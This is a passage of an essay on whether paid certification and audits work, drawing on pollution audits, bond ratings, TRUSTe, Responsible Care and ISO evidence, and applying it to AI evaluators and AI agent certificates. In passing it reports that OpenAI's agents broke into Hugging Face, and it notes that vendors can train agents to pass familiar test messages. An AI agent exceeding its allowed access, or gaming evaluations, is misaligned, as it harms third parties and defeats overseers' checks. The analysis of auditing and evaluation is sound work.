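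Freedman's approach has gained ground in Congress anyway. IVOs are a main provision of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met one of the sponsors to support that provision. OpenAI may like being able to choose its assessors, which would fit Scholl's argument, or it may simply prefer one federal system to several state ones, as it has said it does.

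### An experiment in Gujarat

Analogies with finance can't show how much of the problem comes from clients paying their certifiers, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. The western Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. Before the study began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors probably hadn't taken any.

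The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways, and left the other 240 under the old system.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Technical staff from outside bodies repeated the measurements after a random 20% of audit visits.
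- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that the true figures were usually higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to the journal version of the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations in the journal version, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. A separate team measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audit visit, so this result does not depend on the auditors' reports. The reduction was modest, but it shows that honest reports can change what the audited company does.

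The law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, and the board could fine or close a plant over a bad report. Under a voluntary scheme, a company facing a strict assessor can give up the certificate instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence for compulsory audits, like those Illinois wants for large developers, than for a voluntary certificate such as AIUC-1. The trial also concerned smoke and waste water, and a second team can check those readings by repeating them.

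### Which change did the work

Every plant in the treated group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show which part of it made auditors honest. It may have been the random assignment, since an auditor has nothing to gain by pleasing a plant that cannot dismiss him. It may have been the repeat measurements, which would deter a dishonest auditor whoever paid him. The fixed fee may also have mattered, because if the old price did not cover the cost of taking readings, paying enough would have produced more real ones.

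The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other three changes, so comparing the two years gives a hint about its effect. But by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat visits were real. Separating the four effects cleanly would require 16 groups of plants, one for every combination of changes. With 473 plants, each group would have about 30, probably too few to detect effects of this size.

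A standard owner that copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't count on getting the Gujarat result. Duflo and colleagues recommended that the board adopt random assignment, repeat measurements and fixed payments together. In 2013 they knew of no reform that had stopped companies from buying a favourable report by hiring their own auditor. J-PAL, the research network they belong to, reports that Gujarat's board changed its rules in 2015 to assign auditors at random. The effect of that change is harder to measure because the rule covers the whole state, which leaves no comparison group.

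### Bond ratings before and after the switch

Credit ratings are a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's to rate the same bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. When Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had more to gain from rating generously.

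The comparison does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong. Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before 1974, and investors who pay for warnings may like a harsh agency. But the result is hard to explain if analysts ignore who pays them.

Fairtrade coffee seems to be a counterexample, since de Janvry and colleagues found little improper certification there. The lack of a rival certifier probably helped. But a certifier can also check invoices to see whether a buyer paid the minimum price, whereas estimating the chance that a company will default in ten years takes judgment, which a client's payments can bias without anyone lying.

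An assessment of the retailer's customer-service agent would contain both kinds of finding. Two assessors should agree on whether the agent can open every customer's record, but an assessor could be lenient in judging whether the retailer has tested the agent "adequately".

### Who pays AI evaluators now

The organisations that examine the most advanced models have partly avoided this problem, at least where money is concerned. The non-profit METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated without payment from OpenAI.

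METR can afford to refuse. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because commitments may be spread over several years. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, lists in its *Funders* a $22.7 million grant in October from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. A field that relies on a few large donors has to study what interests them, but those donors are not the companies under examination.

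The companies still control access. METR disclosed that its work on non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research had six days in total at OpenAI's premises. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs, according to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of the report's opening.

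Companies can also limit how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it got four. According to a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms they have the dignity to refuse.

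In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund Accenture's part directly because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

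Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic that promotes the use of Anthropic's models in large companies. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The objection is good and recalls Arthur Andersen. An evaluator can be willing to lose an evaluation contract but much less willing to upset a partner that brings in consulting work.

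Anthropic has since given METR similar access without this commercial tie. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the access includes laptops, desks and the company's internal tools. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove kinds of information agreed in advance, such as sensitive customer data, and METR can tell readers that it has done so. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access.

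### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns.

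The researchers call OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

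Nobody outside can tell who is right, because the evidence would be the messages that OpenAI says the researchers should not have sent. A company has to protect its secrets, and an evaluator's contract does not entitle staff to share whatever they like. But outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees who talk freely, and they learn less when those employees fear losing their jobs over a conversation, even if the company has never paid the evaluators.

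OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

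All three dismissed researchers called these terms a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The blogger thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomes the agreements as a first step and praises the choice of evaluators. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase and says norms for embedded assessment are not yet standardised.

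### Pooling the fees

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

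A pool takes away a company's power to reward its own assessor, but the companies still have some power over the pool. If five developers supply nearly all the money and membership is voluntary, one that dislikes its results can threaten to leave and take about a fifth of the fund's income with it. A levy fixed by law would prevent that. So would having many more payers, which makes deployers easier to certify than developers in this respect. If 2,000 deployers each paid a standard owner $25,000, losing one would barely affect its $50 million budget.

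*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested modelling one on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. Brokers cannot simply resign from it and keep trading with the public. If companies could leave an AI body and keep deploying models, it would have the same weakness as a voluntary pool.

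### Assigning the auditors

Assigning assessors to companies directly prevents companies from shopping for a lenient one, and it was part of the only package of reforms tested in a trial like Gujarat's. Scholl objects that assignment also destroys the competition that was supposed to improve the assessors' methods.

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat suggests that an assigning body could restore some competition among assessors by giving more work to those whose findings hold up when repeated. Assessors, who now compete on speed, would then compete on accuracy. This requires repeatable findings, so it suits measuring how often an agent leaks addresses better than judging whether a model might one day deceive its makers. Scholl could fairly say that his objection still holds for advanced models, which are his main concern.

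### Repeating the work

Re-checks are useful even if clients still choose and pay their auditors. If a second team revisits 20% of audited sites, as in Gujarat, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. At a rate of 2%, the chance falls to 18%. Sparse checks may be one reason the Delve allegations came from a leak and not from a peer reviewer.

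The timing of a repeat audit matters more for AI than for a factory. If a second team tests the retailer's agent six weeks after the first, and the developer has replaced the model in between, a different result can't show whether the first auditor was honest. For a fair comparison, the vendor would have to keep a copy of the version the first auditor saw, which it may not be able to do if it rents the model.

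### Making auditors liable

Holding certifiers liable would make false certificates cost them more without otherwise changing the market. But penalties that arrive late deter less, and a firm can't lose more than it has. An assessor with $2 million in assets risks the same bankruptcy whether its mistake costs $3 million or $300 million. Most AI evaluators are small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Heavy liability would push the work towards large accounting and consulting firms, which can pay claims but also do the most other business with the companies they would assess. Assessors might also retreat to narrow checklists that they can defend in court.

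Koivula and Tlaie would put liability mainly on developers, giving them and their insurers a reason to want a strict assessment. That would reverse the liability shield in Fathom's early plan. It also addresses what Scholl sees as the root of the problem, that neither the seller nor the buyer bears the full cost of a failure.

### Sending a public inspector

Government inspectors don't depend on the plants they inspect for business, but a second trial in Gujarat suggests that inspecting more often may not reduce pollution much. Alongside the audit trial, the researchers hired recently retired pollution board officials to make extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants, which doubled inspections from about two a year to four. The board cited these plants for more violations and threatened to close them more often. Yet their pollution did not fall significantly in the researchers'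 preliminary analysis. The estimated effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, half that of the audit reform, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment was too distant, since several steps lay between an inspector's visit and any real sanction. The trial added visits to an existing system, so it does not compare public inspectors with private auditors. It suggests, though, that an honest inspector achieves little if her office is slow to act.

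Of these remedies, the combination of assigned auditors and re-checks has the best evidence behind it, and the owner of a private standard could adopt both without legislation. AIUC or B Lab could write into its rules that it will assign the auditor for every audit and repeat a fifth of the audits. But companies could still choose between standards. If AIUC-1 became noticeably harder to pass, a software vendor could switch to a rival badge with a similar name, as coffee brands in the United States can choose between two Fair Trade marks. Only a buyer, an insurer or a government that insists on one particular certificate can prevent this.

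## Whether certification changes what companies do

Even an honest audit may change nothing, because the company may have met the standard before it applied. In Gujarat, the researchers could tell that better audits reduced pollution because they had randomly chosen which plants got them. But companies decide whether to seek a voluntary certificate, so differences between certified companies and the rest may come from which companies wanted the certificate, not from certification itself.

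### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 100 retailers run AI customer-service agents. Half are careful, and their agents each leak one customer's address a month. The other half are careless, and their agents each leak five. Now 40 careful retailers and 10 careless ones get a certificate, and none of them changes anything. The certified retailers leak 1.8 addresses a month on average and the others 4.2, so the standard's owner can truthfully announce that certified retailers leak 57% fewer addresses.

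Careless retailers may want the mark more, though, because their leaks have been in the news and business partners distrust them. Suppose 40 careless retailers and 10 careful ones apply, and the certificate cuts each careless retailer's leaks from five addresses a month to four. Certified retailers then leak an average of 3.4 addresses a month, and uncertified ones 1.8. The certificate prevents 40 leaks a month, but this comparison makes it look harmful.

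B Corps may have outscored ordinary businesses before they applied, while Costa Rican coffee mills often turned to Fairtrade because they were struggling to sell.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, is the best-known case of a certificate that attracted the wrong applicants. Reputable companies helped set it up in the 1990s, partly because they preferred private certification to the threatened federal privacy rules. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, and eBay displayed it on its registration page. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

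Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the sites with the seal deserved it. He looked up about half a million of the web's most popular sites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

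By this measure, 50 of the 924 popular sites that TRUSTe had certified (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal.

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(trustworthy, given the seal) = P(seal, given trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)

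Here P(seal) is the share of all sites that hold the seal. If trustworthy sites hold it more often than sites in general, the fraction on the right is greater than one and the visitor should trust the site more. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who noticed the seal should therefore have lowered her estimate of the probability that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

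Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which matters because his result makes SiteAdvisor's ratings look more useful than TRUSTe's seal. The software did run the same tests on every site, though. A bigger problem with the comparison is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked for different things. TRUSTe had no rule against bundling spyware with a download or sending hundreds of messages a week. Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week at one test address. Some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests were probably obeying TRUSTe's rules, which did not cover what visitors cared about. A stricter auditor would not have fixed this problem, which is called means-ends decoupling.

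Sites with sign-up forms and downloads also have more ways to fail such tests than a plain page of text. When Edelman compared only sites with these features, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, but the gap was smaller.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal that belonged to the Better Business Bureau, did better than TRUSTe. It accepted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Three of the 287 popular sites with the BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if those sites had been no different from the rest. Chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in 14, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The stricter checks also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later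 closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

TRUSTe's membership got worse as it grew. Edelman recovered old member lists from the Internet Archive and looked up the sites in SiteAdvisor's recent data. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2000 it had 1,467, of which 1.8% were untrustworthy, and by January 2006 the share was 3.4%. Because he judged past members by their recent behaviour, these figures reflect who joined and left and can't show whether any site's behaviour changed. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so a first batch of reputable members builds up trust that worse sites can later exploit. The well-known companies that first get a new AI certificate may therefore be a poor guide to its later holders.

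### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants fail to earn certification and that every certified site first has to change its policies, practices or website. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. In a comment under the post, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys and TRUSTe's was to make companies change.

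Edelman's figures could be right even if TRUSTe improved every site it certified. If certification cut a site's emails from 400 a week to 200, the seal did some good, but the site would still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Neither side published data on what the sites were doing before they applied, which would settle the matter. TRUSTe's own count doesn't settle it, because rewording one sentence of a privacy policy would qualify as a change.

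Some of Edelman's other evidence makes it doubtful that certification greatly improved companies' practices. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices. Edelman also cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including publicly terminating the marketing company Gratis Internet, and that two sites he had named, Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, were no longer members. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that TRUSTe need not have certified them.

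### Designs that separate selection from change

Edelman's method shows whether shoppers should trust a site with the seal. But a government deciding whether to encourage certification needs to know what certified companies would have done without certification. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for a proxy.

| Design | What researchers compare | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
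| Matching | Certified companies with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and history | The companies may differ in something the data leave out, such as ambition |
| Before and after, with a comparison group | The change in certified companies with the change in others over the same years | Some other event may affect only one group |
| Instrument | Companies that an unrelated pressure pushed towards the certificate with companies that it didn't | The pressure may also affect conduct directly |
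| Random assignment | Companies that a lottery put in the scheme with those it left out | Schemes rarely allow it, and companies may drop out |

The study of Costa Rican coffee mills combined a comparison group with an outside pressure, the world coffee price. Only the Gujarat trial used a lottery. Researchers studying company certificates have mostly had to rely on the other designs, and their largest source of evidence has been chemical plants.

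### Responsible Care

Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste but chose their own targets, and a plan to use less office paper could have met the requirement.

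Members assessed themselves once a year and sent in the result with the chief executive's signature, and no outsider checked it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In its first years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

Scholars disagreed about whether a scheme without formal penalties could work. Sceptics expected polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do little. Others thought members would improve, the worst of them most, because embarrassment in front of their peers would push chief executives to act and companies would adopt new values and share know-how.

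King and Lenox tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

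When the programme began, its members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members didn't close that gap after 1990. Their yearly emissions cuts grew by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 for non-members.

Members may have looked dirtier partly because they counted their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, members' progress relative to their branch was no longer significantly slower than other companies'. But that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, when membership grew from 130 to 160, so it might miss a real difference. Their firmest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up companies' progress.

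King and Lenox suggest that the programme also drew critics' attention to the chemical companies outside it, giving those companies more reason to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefits. An AI certificate could have a similar effect if buyers began asking uncertified vendors the questions on its checklist.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger revisit how the mix of companies that join the programme could bias estimates of its effect in either direction. A simple comparison would understate the effect if companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to learn from others, and overstate it if companies that were about to cut pollution anyway join. They also doubted the reliability of some data used in the earlier study, the yearly change in output that plants report to the EPA. A plant whose output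 fell by 20% should have reported 0.8, but might have written 8 or 80.

The researchers addressed this with an instrumental variable, the political pressure on a company's other plants. A company joins as a whole, but its plants pollute separately. In their example, political pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners faced such pressure elsewhere become cleaner than similar plants, membership is the likely reason. This assumes that what a company learns in New Jersey doesn't make its Louisiana plant cheaper to clean up. That assumption is debatable, and the researchers ran statistical checks on it.

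The study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that joined the programme tended to be those that had more difficulty cutting pollution. After correcting for this, the study found that members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme, and in some versions of the calculation they did worse.

### Adding an outside auditor

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks, with penalties, might make the programme work. The association required its members to get outside certification from 2005, and two teams used the change to test that idea.

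To illustrate the method, suppose yearly accidents per 100 plants fell from 10 before 2005 to 8 afterwards among members, and from 7 to 5 among non-members. Both rates fell by two, so the estimated effect of certification is zero, and something else, such as better equipment, probably caused the fall. Looking only at members would make it seem that the auditors had prevented two accidents a year for every 100 plants.

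*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) applies this kind of comparison to emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examines the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also finds no significant effect, even after accounting for companies choosing to join. Serious accidents are rare, so certification could have prevented a few without the data showing it. That explanation is less plausible for the emissions result, because emissions happen every day.

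These two studies measure what an auditor adds at companies that had already signed up to the code, and the earlier two measure the effect of the code without an auditor. Together, the four studies make a large benefit from either unlikely. The auditors may well have done their job, but if a company can choose its own target for waste, an auditor can only confirm that it has one.

The association is now the American Chemistry Council. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017, and nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo third-party audits. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme. During the period King and Lenox studied, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have advertised a large reduction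 while doing no better than its rivals.

### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

The most favourable evidence concerns ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. It certifies a company's management system, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI, and sets no limit on emissions. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, and the difference remained after the study accounted for past emissions, legal compliance and the fact that facilities chose whether to join.

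Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 facilities and concluded that those certified to ISO 14001 complied with the Clean Air Act better than they would have without certification.

The title of the first study refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties, so the contrast with Responsible Care is puzzling. One possible explanation is that air-pollution regulators already oversaw all these facilities. A company that checks its permits and equipment will break the law by accident less often, and the regulator supplies the penalty that the certificate lacks. Another possible explanation is that the researchers' corrections for differences between facilities that join and those that don't were imperfect, as all such corrections are.

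The effect of certification seems to vary a lot between factories. In a later study of American factories that make transport equipment, Zheng and Hu estimated the effect of ISO 14001 separately for cleaner and dirtier sites. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites that released the most, and it did not reduce the toxic waste that factories sent elsewhere. Certification can apparently get badly run sites to fix obvious problems, but most sites have fewer of these, and companies may look after their own premises more carefully than the waste they send away.

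If AI agents follow this pattern, certification would improve safety most at a retailer whose agent can open every customer's record. Removing that access costs little and prevents many leaks. A retailer that has already removed it would pay the same fee for little further safety.

Evidence on ISO 9001, the general quality standard, is favourable too, though mostly about business success. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to close afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Their injuries became slightly less common, but the cost of those injuries did not fall.

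Matching would pair, say, a machine shop with 80 staff with another of the same size in the same trade. It wouldn't account for one of them having just won a large manufacturer as a customer and got the certificate because that customer insisted. The new orders might then explain the growth. This is a serious possibility, because many suppliers do seek ISO 9000 certificates at a customer's request. The small change in injuries is more relevant to safety than the growth in sales, but less impressive.

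### Breaches and insurance claims

Companies that sell security certificates like to show that certified companies suffer less harm. Insurers' records are useful evidence because a claim involves real money, but, as with the retailers, certified companies may have been safer to begin with. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small companies with a certificate in basic IT security and 1,000 without, and pays 5 claims in the first group and 50 in the second. The insurer can reasonably charge certified companies less because it only needs to predict claims. A government that wants to reduce claims would learn much less from these figures. Companies that already install software updates promptly can easily get such a certificate, so many of the 45 missing claims might not have occurred even without certification.

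Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic IT security, could help researchers separate the effect of certification from the carefulness of the companies that seek it. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, and a company that applies because of a contract tells researchers less about its own carefulness than one that applies unprompted. Researchers could compare the change in contractors' insurance claims after the requirement took effect with the change at similar companies that never bid for such work. This would give a better estimate of the certificate's effect. An insurer could also compare each policyholder's claims before and after certification.

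Breach counts can make SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates look less effective than they are. Large companies are more likely to hold them and are more attractive to attackers. Careful companies also notice a larger share of their breaches. Suppose a careful retailer's AI agent leaks 10 addresses a year and the company finds nine of them in its logs, while a careless retailer's agent leaks 40 and the company finds four. If both report what they find, the careful retailer reports more than twice as many leaked addresses despite leaking a quarter as many. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that measured their emissions accurately.

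A fair study would have to count leaks the same way at certified and uncertified companies, as SiteAdvisor did for websites. Researchers could pose as customers and try to get each company's AI agent to reveal other people's addresses.

### Measuring what AI certificates do

ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old, and AIUC-1 is newer. Studies of Responsible Care used between 10 and 15 years of data. Anyone researching AI certificates now has few certified companies, a short period to study, and no public record of harm comparable to the reports chemical plants must file with the EPA. Announcements by certificate holders are easy to find, but they don't show whether certification changed what those companies do.

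Small samples make it hard to tell whether certification reduces leaks. If 5% of uncertified agents had a reportable leak in a year and certification halved that rate, a researcher would need about 900 certified agents and 900 comparable uncertified ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. She would need far fewer if she instead sent each agent a few thousand hostile messages and measured how often it gave way, because every agent would give her a failure rate.

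AIUC already runs such tests. It could record how each agent performs when its vendor applies, before the vendor fixes anything, and again a year later. An improvement alone wouldn't show that certification helped, because developers keep releasing better underlying models, which might improve all agents. AIUC would also need scores from vendors that use the same model and never applied. And it would need to test with messages that vendors hadn't seen, since a vendor can train an agent to refuse familiar ones.

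Randomly choosing which applicants have to wait would give the clearest evidence of whether certification changes what companies do. If 200 vendors applied in the same month and AIUC could handle only 100, it could pick 100 at random and make the others wait six months. Both groups would have wanted the certificate, so a difference between them could not be due to the kind of company that applies. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and could have done this. The vendors that waited would lose some sales, but an overloaded scheme makes some applicants wait anyway.

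Buyers could inadvertently help researchers measure the effect of certification. If a large retail group required all its suppliers to get certified by July, the careless ones would have to apply along with the careful ones. Researchers could then compare these suppliers' AI agents with those of vendors that supply other retailers.

### What goes with real change

The schemes in these studies differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute a result to a single feature, but some patterns recur.

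Certification changes little when its standards repeat existing duties. TRUSTe required sites to let users unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required, and to encrypt card numbers, which the card networks already required. Its entry rules could not have improved a site that already followed the law and the card networks' rules. An AI certificate would have the same weakness if it mainly required a retailer to obey privacy law.

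Results also look better where outsiders can observe a company's conduct directly. Auditors in Gujarat observed smoke, and Fairtrade's inspectors observed how cooperatives treated their own employees. Responsible Care's auditors checked companies that had set their own goals, and two studies detected no benefit from the audits.

Penalties seem to matter, especially when a government backs them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It has twice passed its assessments of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The Institute also dealt with few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Most AI certifiers lack these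 advantages.

Publicity might achieve some of what a regulator would. Edelman recommended that trust authorities publish the complaints they receive about certified sites, or that a regulator collect them. He also proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. King and Lenox thought the press and campaign groups could pressure companies if they had data on each company's performance.

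TRUSTe's claim that its job was to change companies points to a conflict that none of these features removes. A certifier that accepts only careful companies gives buyers a lot of information but changes few of those companies. Accepting careless companies and working to improve them can do more good, but the mark means less while that work goes on, as with Fairwork's "Onboard" level. A standard owner could ease the conflict by publishing each company's test results at entry and at every later check. Buyers could then avoid an agent that still fails on one hostile message in ten, and researchers would have the baseline they lacked for TRUSTe.

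## What an audit can establish about a deployed AI system

Published test results help buyers only if they show how an agent behaves with real customers. An auditor can determine with certainty whether a retailer's customer-service agent can open every customer's record, and she can estimate how often it gives wrong answers. She mostly has to rely on the developer's own account of how it built and tested the underlying model.

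### What the retailer can show

With a few weeks and the retailer's cooperation, she could check the following.

| What she checks | Documents she would read | A test that is hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data the agent can reach | Permission settings in the customer database and refund system | Use the agent's own login to try to open another customer's record |
| Human approval | The rule for refunds above $200, and the approval records | Plant 20 improper requests in the queue and count how many the staff stop |
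| Logs | Stored conversations and actions | Pick 30 refunds from the bank statement and look for each one in the logs |
| Incident reports | The retailer's list of failures | Pick 30 complaints about the agent and see whether the serious ones reached the list |
| Staff duties | The names of those who approve changes and can switch the agent off | Ask whoever is on duty on a Saturday night to switch it off |
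| Response to failed tests | Test results and repairs | Follow three failures from discovery to the repeat test |

The auditor starts from the bank statement because it also shows refunds that nobody logged. The planted requests test whether the manager checks refunds before approving them, since a manager who approved all 400 last month at eight seconds each has followed the rule without checking anything. The auditor could also pose as an upset customer and ask for a person, to see whether the agent transfers her. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells customer-service agents, lists weak escalation controls among the common risks of such agents.

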